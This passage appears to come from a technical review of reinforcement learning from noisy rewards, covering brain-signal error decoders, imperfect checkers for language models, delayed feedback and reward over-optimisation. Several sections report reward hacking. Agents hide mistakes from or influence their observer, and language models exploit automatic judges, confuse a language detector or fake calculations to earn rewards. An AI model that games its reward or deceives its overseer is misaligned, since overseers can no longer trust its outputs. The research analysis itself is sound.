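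This matters for methods that favor prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this to choose training prompts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies Razin and colleagues' bound to RLVR, where most prompts are so easy or so hard that their rewards hardly vary, and concentrates attempts on the rest. With a nearly perfect checker, near-zero variance does identify prompts from which a model can learn little. But the maze decoder's rewards would have a variance of 0.21 even when every move was right and there was nothing to learn.

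Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, add random noise to a checker's rewards, partly because of Razin and colleagues' theorem. They report matching ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and scoring 4 per cent higher after similar training times. The theorem doesn't justify adding the noise, because the noise doesn't help to tell good outputs from bad ones. The gains may be real, perhaps because the noise increases exploration, but several of the main results use Qwen2.5-7B, and entirely random rewards have also raised scores in some models of that family.

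Scaling up the rewards does not help. Razin and colleagues note that this magnifies the sampling noise along with the gradient, and it did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. GRPO automatically does something similar when it divides by a group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if one answer scores higher than the rest of its group, which are tied, it gets the same advantage as a lone right answer among wrong ones, however small the difference.

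When scores in a group differ only because of noise, dividing by their standard deviation still gives the policy a full-sized update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how often an answer whose true score is one standard deviation from the group average gets an advantage with the right sign. In groups of eight with normally distributed errors, the formula gives 86 per cent when the noise is as large as the true spread and 54 per cent when it is ten times as large. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of outputs when the reward was a learned, noisy score, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

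### When finer rewards do harm

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance in reward helps only when it comes from differences in quality. They compared the scores a reward model gave to different answers when the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Two correct answers, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −1.3 and −19.3 respectively. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, scored −18.8. Training on such scores would teach a policy to prefer some right answers over others, and even a wrong answer over a right one.

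Their remedy is to make the reward coarser. They run the reward model repeatedly, switching off random parts of its network each time, to see how much each score varies. They then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. In tests on instruction-following and mathematics, training on the grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original scores and was often much better.

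Their proof that grouping need not lose information assumes that the errors are smaller than half the gap between levels of quality. Single-trial brain responses are much noisier than that, and thresholding them loses information, as the comparison of four tries with six shows. The argument is more relevant to lasting differences in how an observer responds, such as a stronger brain response to the more surprising of two equally good moves.

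Even accurate partial credit can hinder learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from Razin's group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre output if it starts out much likelier to produce that output than the best one. In their example, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first moves almost entirely to the mediocre output. Its rewards then hardly vary, so the gradient nearly vanishes and escaping can take arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output −1 as well is an error, but a beneficial one, because the policy then moves straight to the best output.

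They found the same effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model learning to follow two instructions at once. When it got half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward given only for following both led it to learn both. In other cases partial credit worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also designed a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

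A robot learning from graded brain responses is most likely to settle on nearly right behaviour when that behaviour is easy to find and right behaviour is rare. An arm that usually stops just beside its target might receive a reward of 0.8 each time, which would do little to change its behaviour. But if the arm never reaches the target by chance, penalising near misses as heavily as all other misses would leave it with nothing to learn from.

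## Delayed responses and the assignment of credit

A constant delay barely slows learning, because the learner can count back from each response to the action that caused it. An unpredictable delay slows learning much more, because some responses are credited to the wrong action. If only a third are credited to the right one, a learner using the ErrP decoder from Xu and colleagues' maze needs about 64 tries of each action, instead of about 6, to tell an always-right action from an always-wrong one.

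### How late each signal arrives

The ErrP is the fastest of these signals. Poole and Lee put its negative peak at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and its positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A facial reaction can begin almost as quickly but may take seconds to unfold. Its start depends on how long the person needs to understand what happened. Skin conductance typically begins to rise one to three seconds after an event and takes several more to subside. Santaniello and colleagues give a latency of 5 to 7 seconds for the blood-oxygen response. If an agent moved every 1.5 seconds, this response to a mistake would appear three to five moves later.

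Equipment also adds delays. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) found that their robot arm began a programmed mistake 0.210 seconds after the software marked it, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 seconds, so they added 0.210 seconds to the marked time. Their filter also delayed parts of the brain response, because a filter running live can use only past samples. A negative peak that usually precedes the main positive peak appeared after it. This did not harm the decoding, because they had calibrated the decoder on recordings with the same distortion.

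Shifting the signal by a fixed amount of time cannot correct for a delay that varies from one response to the next, or separate responses that overlap. Blood oxygen rises and falls over many seconds, so the signal at any moment mixes responses to several moves. Santaniello and colleagues labelled each window of their recordings by how the program was playing at the window's end. In their watching tasks, once the program started playing badly, it continued until the episode ended, so most windows would have had the right label despite the lag. Isolated mistakes would be much harder to locate.

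### Misattribution as noise

Suppose the learner credits a fraction q of responses to the right action, and the rest come from unrelated actions whose average reward is m. The average rewards are then

right action: q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)m

wrong action: qe₀ + (1 − q)m

Subtracting one from the other cancels the unrelated part and leaves q(1 − e₀ − e₁), or qJ. Misattribution therefore affects the average in the same way as a worse decoder.

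With the maze decoder's error rates and half of the other actions wrong, m is 0.485. If q is one third, a right action earns 0.557 on average and a wrong one 0.413. The gap is 0.143, a third of the original 0.43. The number of tries grows roughly as 1/q², so it increases about ninefold. The rewards also vary slightly more, which brings the number of tries to about 64.

This calculation assumes that neighbouring actions are unrelated. If mistakes tend to occur close together, a misplaced penalty will often fall on another mistake and do less damage.

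### Waiting for the response or sharing the credit

The simplest remedy is to slow the agent down, as Xu and colleagues and Iturrate and colleagues did, so that the decoder can read a fixed window after each move before the next one begins. This takes more of the observer's time, and some machines, such as a moving car, cannot pause after every decision.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008 for deliberate feedback, lets the agent keep moving. It divides the credit for each response among recent moves, using an assumed distribution of delays:

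credit for a move = probability that the delay lies between (response time − end of move) and (response time − start of move)

Suppose each move lasts one second, a response arrives just as a move ends, and the assumed delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.28 to 4 seconds. The latest move gets 19 per cent of the credit and the three before it get 27 per cent each.

Poole and Lee describe two ways to use these shares. One adds up the responses that follow each move, weighted by credit, and trains the agent to predict that total. The other predicts each response as a weighted sum of the feedback expected for recent moves, then corrects those expectations when the prediction is wrong. If one of the moves usually draws a penalty, the second method includes that penalty in its prediction and so attributes less of it to the other moves.

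How much harm sharing credit does depends on the delays. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer whose feedback arrived during the same move 30 per cent of the time, one move later 60 per cent and two moves later 10 per cent. The table applies those delays to the maze decoder, again with half of the other moves wrong. The last two rows use the first of TAMER's two methods.

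| How the learner credits each response | Tries of each action, always right against always wrong |
|---|---|
| No delay | 6 |
| All to the latest move | 80 |
| All to the move before it | 19 |
| Equally among the last three moves | 21 |
| In proportion to the true delays | 15 |

Equal sharing needs 21 tries rather than 64 because each move collects three responses, always including its own. Knowing the true delays helps somewhat. Slowing the agent to a third of its speed would let every response arrive before the next move, but six slow tries would take as long as 18 fast ones, so waiting would take about as long as sharing here.

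A badly chosen delay distribution can do more damage. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network, worked well with a uniform distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds and much worse with a gamma distribution, which concentrates the credit around one delay.

### Late, missing and discontinued feedback

Arakawa and colleagues also allowed for feedback that was missing or stopped altogether. Their DQN-TAMER agent has two networks. One is a standard deep Q-network (DQN) that learns from the task's own reward, and the other uses Deep TAMER to predict the observer's feedback. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on feedback shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

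In the main test, the agent had to cross a maze on an eight-by-eight grid. A simulated observer gave +1 when a move reduced the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. It measured distance in horizontal and vertical steps, ignoring walls, so it would penalise a necessary detour, which is a good reason to let the feedback fade. The learner wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two moves were equally likely.

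When feedback arrived without delay, simply adding it to the task's reward beat learning from the task alone. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful, but in this maze it only removed that advantage. DQN-TAMER performed best when feedback was delayed or infrequent. In a further test where feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stagnated because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER continued to improve using the task's reward.

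Declining feedback is a realistic problem. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. Poole and Lee still doubt that the simulated observer represents a real one, because people tend to be too positive and change their standards as the agent improves. They also point out that DQN-TAMER needs a task reward, which may not exist.

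Arakawa and colleagues had a real person watch a small robot car in a physical maze while a camera and a classifier classified the person's expression. A happy expression gave +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness gave −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so J was about 0.7 if both kinds of error were equally common. The car learned to navigate the maze, but this was a demonstration and not a controlled comparison.

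It is unclear how involuntary such expressions are. Santaniello and colleagues note that some of these systems require people to adjust their faces consciously. In Li and colleagues' study of 561 people training an agent to play a version of *Super Mario*, telling trainers to use facial expressions made their feedback easier to predict. A simulation in the same study suggested that an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. However, the clearest expressions may have been the most deliberate.

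Missing responses are a bigger problem for ErrPs than for facial expressions, because an ErrP decoder normally treats no response as approval, while a face reader can treat a neutral face as no feedback. If an observer is inattentive half the time and the maze decoder raises its usual number of false alarms, J falls to 0.215 and the learner needs about 27 tries of each action. If the learner could recognise and skip the unattended moves, it would need about 12 tries of each action, including the skipped ones.

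### Eligibility traces and whole episodes

An ordinary return already gives earlier moves some credit for late rewards. If a penalty arrives one move late, the return for the move that caused it still includes the penalty, multiplied by the discount factor γ. In the arm experiment γ was 0.4, so 40 per cent of the penalty would remain.

Eligibility traces speed up this process. Each time the agent takes an action, it sets that action's trace to 1, then multiplies the trace by γλ at every later step, where λ is between 0 and 1. When a reward differs from what it expected, the agent adjusts the value of every recent action in proportion to that action's trace. If γλ is 0.5, the latest action receives the full adjustment, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter.

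Eligibility traces always give the most credit to the latest action, which is wrong for a signal with a known lag. An experimenter could fix this by starting each trace after the lag has passed. The traces would still add variance, because noise in later rewards also affects each action's value. If the reward errors are independent and equal in size, a γλ of 0.5 raises the variance by a third, and a γλ of 0.9 makes it more than five times as large.

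Scoring whole episodes avoids having to locate individual mistakes, provided the responses arrive before scoring. With 20 moves per episode, the maze decoder could distinguish an always-right policy from an always-wrong one after one episode of each. But if half of the other 19 moves were wrong at random, it would take about 145 episodes with each version of a particular move to work out whether that move was right. A slow signal such as blood oxygen is therefore better suited to comparing whole policies or long stretches of behaviour than to correcting single actions.

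### When nothing marks the moment of the error

A robot in continuous motion makes no separate moves that an experimenter can align the recording to, so the decoder has to find the moment of the mistake as well as recognise the response. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, were among the first to study this, with ten people playing a video game. *Feel Your Reach* describes a later experiment in which 15 people steered a cursor with a joystick and lost control of it at unexpected moments. In both studies, the people being recorded were controlling something themselves.

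Lopes-Dias and colleagues moved to detecting errors live, which they believed nobody had reported before. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their own hand. In 30 per cent of trials, the arm stopped responding and rose 5 centimetres. The decoder examined a 450-millisecond stretch of EEG every 18 milliseconds and registered an error when two consecutive stretches passed a threshold chosen for that person. If it detected the arm's error, the person regained control.

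The detector identified errors in 70.0 per cent of error trials and raised no false alarm in 86.8 per cent of error-free trials. J is therefore 0.57 per trial, but this depends on trial length. Error-free trials lasted only about two seconds, so if false alarms occur at a steady rate, having them in 13.2 per cent of these trials corresponds to about four a minute. For a robot that makes one mistake a minute, only about one detection in seven would be real.

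Most detections came within a second of the error, but some participants had another cluster later, perhaps because the decoder responded to the arm moving again. Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted a detection at any point in the trial after the error as a success. That is reasonable for handing back control, but a late detection used as a reward would penalise whatever the robot was doing by then. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the same group later achieved live detection in people with spinal cord injuries.

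In *Advancing passive BCIs*, Pan, Zander and Klug (2024) tested a decoder on people wearing a powered brace that bent and straightened the right arm. The brace occasionally made an error, reversing direction for a quarter of a second. Given the time each error began, the decoder detected 83 per cent of errors and correctly classified 97 per cent of error-free movements, for a J of 0.80. When it had to search a continuous recording, it found 58 of 96 errors (60 per cent), even though the researchers supplied the number of errors and used the experiment's rules to exclude some periods.

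Accuracy with known timing was a poor guide to performance without it. When the timing was known, the decoder's balanced accuracy was almost the same for two of the eight participants, at about 93 per cent. In the continuous recordings, it found 10 of 12 errors for one and 3 of 12 for the other. It placed the errors it did find within about a tenth of a second of their true start, on average, so the main problem was missed errors rather than mistimed ones.

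Three months later, Pan and colleagues tested the decoder live on one of the participants without recalibrating it. They chose a strict threshold, which kept the false-alarm rate to 1.7 per cent. Their published scores imply that the decoder detected 12 of 20 errors. It did equally well whether or not the person squeezed a ball on noticing an error. This suggests that it was not relying on brain activity from the squeeze, although each condition had only ten errors.

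Both experiments used abrupt mistakes with a clear beginning. In most of the studies reviewed in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, the experimenters also programmed the robot's mistakes. A robot that slowly drifts off course is harder to judge, because observers may notice the problem at different times, and the action that caused it may have happened much earlier.

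Neither live experiment trained a policy. Kim, Shin and Lee did train a continuously moving simulated arm, but they replayed EEG in two-second segments aligned to the moment of feedback, so their decoder never had to find a mistake in a continuous signal.

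## Errors that depend on what the agent does

A decoder with a fairly good average J can still train a robot to prefer a wrong action if the decoder's errors favour that action over the right one. In a controlled test on a language model, one error of this kind cut accuracy from 86 per cent to below 1 per cent. Random errors affecting half of all wrong answers lowered the same model's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

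### A blind spot behind a good average

Suppose a robot can make a correct move or either of two wrong ones. The decoder wrongly flags 30 per cent of correct moves as errors, so a correct move is rewarded 70 per cent of the time. It flags the first wrong move 79 per cent of the time, so that move is rewarded 21 per cent of the time. It flags the second only 20 per cent of the time, so that move is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and training favours it over the correct one.

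Averaging over all mistakes hides the decoder's failure on the second kind. If the robot starts out right half the time and nine-tenths of its mistakes are of the first kind, the decoder detects 73 per cent of all wrong moves. J is then 0.43, the same as for Xu and colleagues' maze decoder. A local J, which compares one wrong action with the right action in the same situation, is 0.49 for the first kind of mistake and −0.10 for the second.

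In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each move's probability by e raised to that move's average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The robot's share of right moves rises from 50 per cent to 81 per cent after six or seven rounds. It then falls to 50 per cent after 23 rounds and about 2 per cent after 60, although the average proxy reward rises throughout training.

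The sign of J still determines the direction of learning at each moment, but J depends on which mistakes the robot is making. Accuracy peaks when J, averaged over the remaining mistakes, reaches zero. An experimenter who measured J before training and stopped after seven rounds would see no sign of a problem.

A checker's error rate can similarly depend on which language model it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, working without reference answers, rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

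### The part of the gradient that J leaves out

Let δ be the difference between an action's average proxy reward and the value that the overall error rates predict for it, e₀ + J × true reward. For a single decision, the policy gradient then has two parts:

proxy gradient = J × true gradient + Cov(δ, ∇ log π(a | s))

The constant e₀ drops out, as it does for random errors. The last term is the average of δ∇ log π(a | s), which equals the covariance of δ and ∇ log π(a | s) because ∇ log π(a | s) averages to zero. If errors are random, δ is zero for every action and only the first term remains. Cai and colleagues derive a similar covariance term for their forward correction and acknowledge that correcting for average error rates does not remove it.

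For the overlooked mistake in the example, δ is 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53. The first term puts the mistake 0.43 behind the right move, and the second adds 0.53, so the mistake ends up 0.10 ahead. Dividing the reward by J, as the backward correction does, would increase that lead to 0.23.

Some uneven errors cause no covariance. For example, if an observer is lenient about everything the robot does in one position, the baseline for that position removes the extra reward. In a task with many steps, however, the robot can choose which positions to visit, so it has an incentive to visit the one where the observer is lenient.

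A standard bound limits the damage when no action's average reward is far wrong. Suppose the average proxy reward is within e of the true reward for every action in every state. The error in a policy's value is then at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). The proxy could undervalue the best policy by that much and overvalue another by the same amount, so the policy with the highest proxy value loses at most

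2e/(1 − γ)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a more general version of this result, for agents whose model of the world is also wrong.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so an e of 0.05 limits the loss to a tenth of that maximum. A robot would lose the full tenth if two moves with true rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 both appeared to give 0.50 and it always chose the worse one.

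The bound assumes that training finds the best policy for the proxy and that the error never exceeds e, even for actions that never came up in calibration, so an average error of 0.05 would not be enough. For the overlooked mistake, the error is 0.80, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound is also loose for random errors. With the maze decoder's false-penalty rate of 0.30, it allows a loss of 60 per cent of the maximum, even in endless tasks where random errors do not change which policy is best.

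### Which mistakes observers miss

Xu and colleagues compared how well the decoder detected different mistakes in their maze. They counted 71 distinct errors, each a particular action in a particular cell. In 37 of them, the program moved to a wrong cell, an error of commission. In the other 34, it wrongly stayed where it was, an error of omission. The decoder detected 77 per cent of the errors of commission and 72 per cent of the errors of omission. Nine of the ten errors it detected best were errors of commission.

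The 5-point gap is uncertain. Detection rates for the 71 moves, averaged over people, had a standard deviation of 13 points. If both groups varied that much, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 11. The top ten looks more convincing, since ten moves drawn at random would include nine or more errors of commission only about 1 per cent of the time. But moves that people saw only a few times tend to land at both extremes of a ranking, so the bottom ten matters too.

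Small counts could also explain why, within individual participants' data, the decoder's accuracy varied about twice as much between wrong moves as between right ones, with average standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.14. Xu and colleagues infer that some mistakes produce clearer brain responses than others. But chance alone would produce a spread of 0.28 if every wrong move had the same 73 per cent chance of detection and each person saw it two or three times. It would produce a spread of 0.14 if each person saw each right move about 11 times. Sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, or under 600 moves, so counts this low are plausible.

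Pooling the 12 participants gives 24 to 30 showings of each wrong move. With that many showings, chance alone would produce a spread of 8 or 9 points, so the 13-point spread suggests real differences of roughly 10 points. Differences of that size would rarely make a local J negative for the average participant, but for the worst participant, whose J was 0.16, they would do so for about one wrong move in twenty. Identifying such a move would be slow, because confirming a local J of −0.10 takes about 100 showings of the wrong move and 100 of the right one.

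People could see even the omissions in this maze, because the program blinked when it hit a wall. A robot that fails to pick up a dropped glass gives no such cue, so its observer may never have a distinct response to the failure. Training could then favour doing nothing.

### Surprise, habituation and movement

An ErrP may partly reflect surprise rather than disapproval. Xu and colleagues describe it as a response to "incongruent (or erroneous)" events. They also cite recordings from monkeys in which cells in the anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, became active when an expected reward did not arrive. A missing reward is both bad and unexpected, so this result fits both explanations. Neuroscientists still disagree about related responses to feedback, and in some experiments unexpectedly good outcomes also produced them.

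In an extreme case, the decoder would detect only surprise. It might raise an alarm on 70 per cent of right or wrong moves, whichever were rarer, and on 30 per cent of the more common kind. J would then be 0.4 while most moves were right and −0.4 while most were wrong, so training would reinforce whatever the robot mostly did at the start. Real ErrPs cannot be this simple, because the arm in Iturrate and colleagues' study began with random moves and still learned. The volunteers knew the target, so they may have expected moves towards it however badly the arm had been doing. The decoder is more likely to mistake a right move for an error when the observer did not foresee it than when such moves are merely rare.

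Errors may become easier to detect as they become rarer, because the P300, which often overlaps with the ErrP, generally grows when the event that causes it becomes less frequent. But an observer's attention may also wander during long stretches without a mistake. Iturrate and colleagues' runs were too short to show what happens after an hour of watching. Their decoder's overall accuracy stayed steady, but one of its error rates could have risen while the other fell.

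Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event, could make a persistent mistake harder to detect. But habituation and inattention alone can lower a local J no further than zero. If a wrong move produced no brain response at all, the maze decoder would still raise an alarm about 30 per cent of the time, as it does for right moves. J becomes negative only if something makes the decoder raise alarms more often for the right move than for the wrong one.

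Surprise and movement could both make the decoder's errors depend on what the robot does. If a large correct move makes the observer's eyes travel further than a small wrong one, a decoder that picks up eye movements may penalise the correct move more often. The robot would then learn to make small moves. Muscle activity from flinching or leaning forward for a better view can cause the same problem. An experimenter would need to repeat Iturrate and colleagues' check for eye movements with each new robot or set of electrodes.

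A local J of zero can also do harm in a longer task. If the observer never watches one corner, every move there would earn 0.70 on average, as much as a correct move elsewhere, so a robot that wandered in could not raise its average reward by leaving.

### Changing the observer instead of the work

The observer's attention and mood are part of a robot's environment. A learning algorithm reinforces any action that reliably leads to fewer penalties, including one that only makes mistakes harder to notice. A robot arm might learn to turn to hide its gripper. If its reward came from the observer's pulse, it might learn to bore the observer. It could learn these behaviours by trial and error, without understanding people.

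For bodily signals, these are arguments rather than observations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) lists a deceived or improperly influenced supervisor as one possible source of false rewards, but does not test it. It also describes a real case in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Language models have also exploited automatic judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94 per cent of a model's outputs turned into the same stock phrase.

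The discount factor limits how much an agent can gain by influencing the observer in advance. At a γ of 0.4, as in the arm experiment, avoiding a penalty ten moves from now is worth about 0.0001 times as much as avoiding one immediately. At 0.99, it is worth 0.90 times as much. The arm therefore had almost nothing to gain from gradually calming its observer, but it would still have gained by hiding a mistake as it happened.

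### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem. In each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for the actual environment would.

Their first theorem shows that no agent can do well in every case if any true reward and any corruption are possible. For every true reward function, there is an opposite one, in which a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and a corruption function that makes the two look identical to the agent. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Its worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any agent could have.

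Agents can still fail under stronger assumptions. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which only two states give false rewards, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still settle permanently in a state with a false reward, and so can one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten possibly corrupt states, either agent can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. The uniform bound does not help here, because a state's observed reward can be very high while its true reward is close to zero.

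An agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so repeated readings won't reveal an error that is always present there. If the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor and makes it read high, every reading the robot takes there will wrongly indicate a high reward.

Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, and it can observe a state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority of the reports must be correct. With one distorting state, three are enough. It is also enough to observe the reward from a single state known to be safe. Under either condition, the agent can learn the true reward in a finite expected time, and its average regret can then fall to zero.

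An experimenter collecting bodily signals could record a robot's moves and show them again later, to a rested observer or to several people. That would help if the original errors came from fatigue, electrical interference or a blocked view. Xu and colleagues' method collects brain responses before training, so the agent being trained cannot distract the observer.

Neither approach would correct a misunderstanding that every observer shares, such as mistaking a safe detour for an error. Everitt and colleagues note that irrational or mistaken human judgements probably need different assumptions from sensor faults. Their theorem also assumes that reports from sound states are exact, whereas a brain-signal decoder would need many repetitions to produce each exact report.

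### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact checker provided the true reward, and the researchers altered its verdicts by simple rules. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, and the model gave four answers to each.

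The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 further questions, with 16 attempts at each.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false rewards, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false penalties, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
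| Accepts anything with a word typical of sound working | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a word typical of unsound working | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false penalties did little harm because the models could avoid the rejected format and still answer correctly. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Models can adapt this way only if the checker accepts some other form of correct answer. If it rejected every answer to one kind of question, the model would learn nothing from those questions.

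Systematic false rewards were worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning a reward by about step 50, so there was little left to learn from. The two words had different effects because each came with a different style of answer. One came with ordinary step-by-step working, while the other came with answers in which the model wrote as if it had run a calculation and made up the result.

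To find out when a model exploits such an error, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. A positive value means those answers tend to be better than others to the same question.

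| Answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did no harm, because training on the true reward made it less frequent before the model could exploit it. Phrases associated with right answers became more frequent as right answers did, and accuracy then levelled off too low.

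Average error rates did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted both. But the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently in one direction.

A brain-signal decoder would rarely make the same error every time, so the tests with less reliable triggers are especially relevant. When the most harmful word triggered a false reward only 80 per cent of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the models no longer exploited the false reward. Right answers always earned a reward in these tests, so they remained the better choice once the models could produce them. The maze decoder rewards a right move only 70 per cent of the time, so a mistake it rewarded 80 per cent of the time would be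 the better choice.

The researchers chose the errors and used only one kind of task, so the scores will not apply directly to a robot. But the main pattern recurred across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The starting policy also mattered. The error that ruined two other models did not harm an instruction-tuned model, which never produced the word involved.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact checker for some of the training steps. One step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. An experimenter using brain signals could similarly mix in deliberate ratings, but a signal with a serious blind spot might need so many ratings that it would save little effort.

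Researchers can detect some systematic errors without knowing the right answer to every question. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers by rewriting a correct answer in equivalent forms, so any rejection must be an error. A similar test for a brain-signal decoder could show people the same robot mistake mirrored, in another colour or at another speed. If the detection rate changed substantially, the decoder or the observer would be responding to something other than the mistake.

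## Over-optimisation against a learned reward

When a policy is trained hard on an imperfect learned reward, its performance on the true reward often improves, levels off and then gets worse, while its score on the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past the turning point over-optimisation. Keeping the policy close to the starting policy, stopping early and collecting new labels can all limit the decline, but each works well only if the experimenter has some information about the true reward.

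An experimenter could fit a learned reward to decoded brain responses by training a network to predict the decoder's output from the situation and the robot's move. The network could then score moves that nobody has watched. This saves the observer's time, but it also means that nobody reacts when the robot does something new.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a reward model scores 100 possible actions. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. Each score is the true value plus the error, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

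Suppose a reward model scores 100 actions, and each score is the action's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.5, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.5. True values and errors contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so the action with the highest score has, on average, a true value of about 1.8 and an error of about 1.8. A perfect reward model would have chosen an action with an average true value of 2.5.

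A test set of randomly chosen actions would not reveal an error of this size. The errors average zero over all the actions, and the model ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly. The average error is 1.8 only for the action the model scores highest, because a large positive error helps push an action to the top.

Choosing from more actions widens the gap between the highest score and the true value of the chosen action, but that true value still rises. With 10,000 actions, the highest score averages 5.4 and the true value of the chosen action averages 2.7. For normal distributions, the real share of a high score is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, that share would be a tenth, and the highest-scoring of 100 actions would have an average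 true value of only 0.8, which is still better than that of an action chosen at random.

### When a higher score means a worse result

The true reward can fall if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the model's training data. Suppose a robot hands objects to people, who prefer faster handovers up to a point. Let x be the handover speed, where x = 1 is the fastest in the calibration session, and let the true reward be x − x²/4. A straight line fitted to the calibration data gives a proxy reward of about 0.04 + 0.75x, which is within 0.04 of the true reward at the speeds people saw.

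The true reward peaks at 1 when the robot moves twice as fast as it did in calibration. At five times that speed, the true reward is −1.25 and the proxy reward is 3.8. More calibration data from the original range of speeds would barely change the line.

Gao and colleagues give a similar example with the length of a language model's answers. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

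Errors have a heavy tail when the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL divergence.

Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The starting policy then produces an output with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. If training raises this to once in a hundred, the average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. The policy could gain at least as much by producing an output with an error above 100,000 once in ten thousand tries, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. The other 99.99 per cent of its outputs would be no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation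 of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors have thin tails and are independent of the true value.

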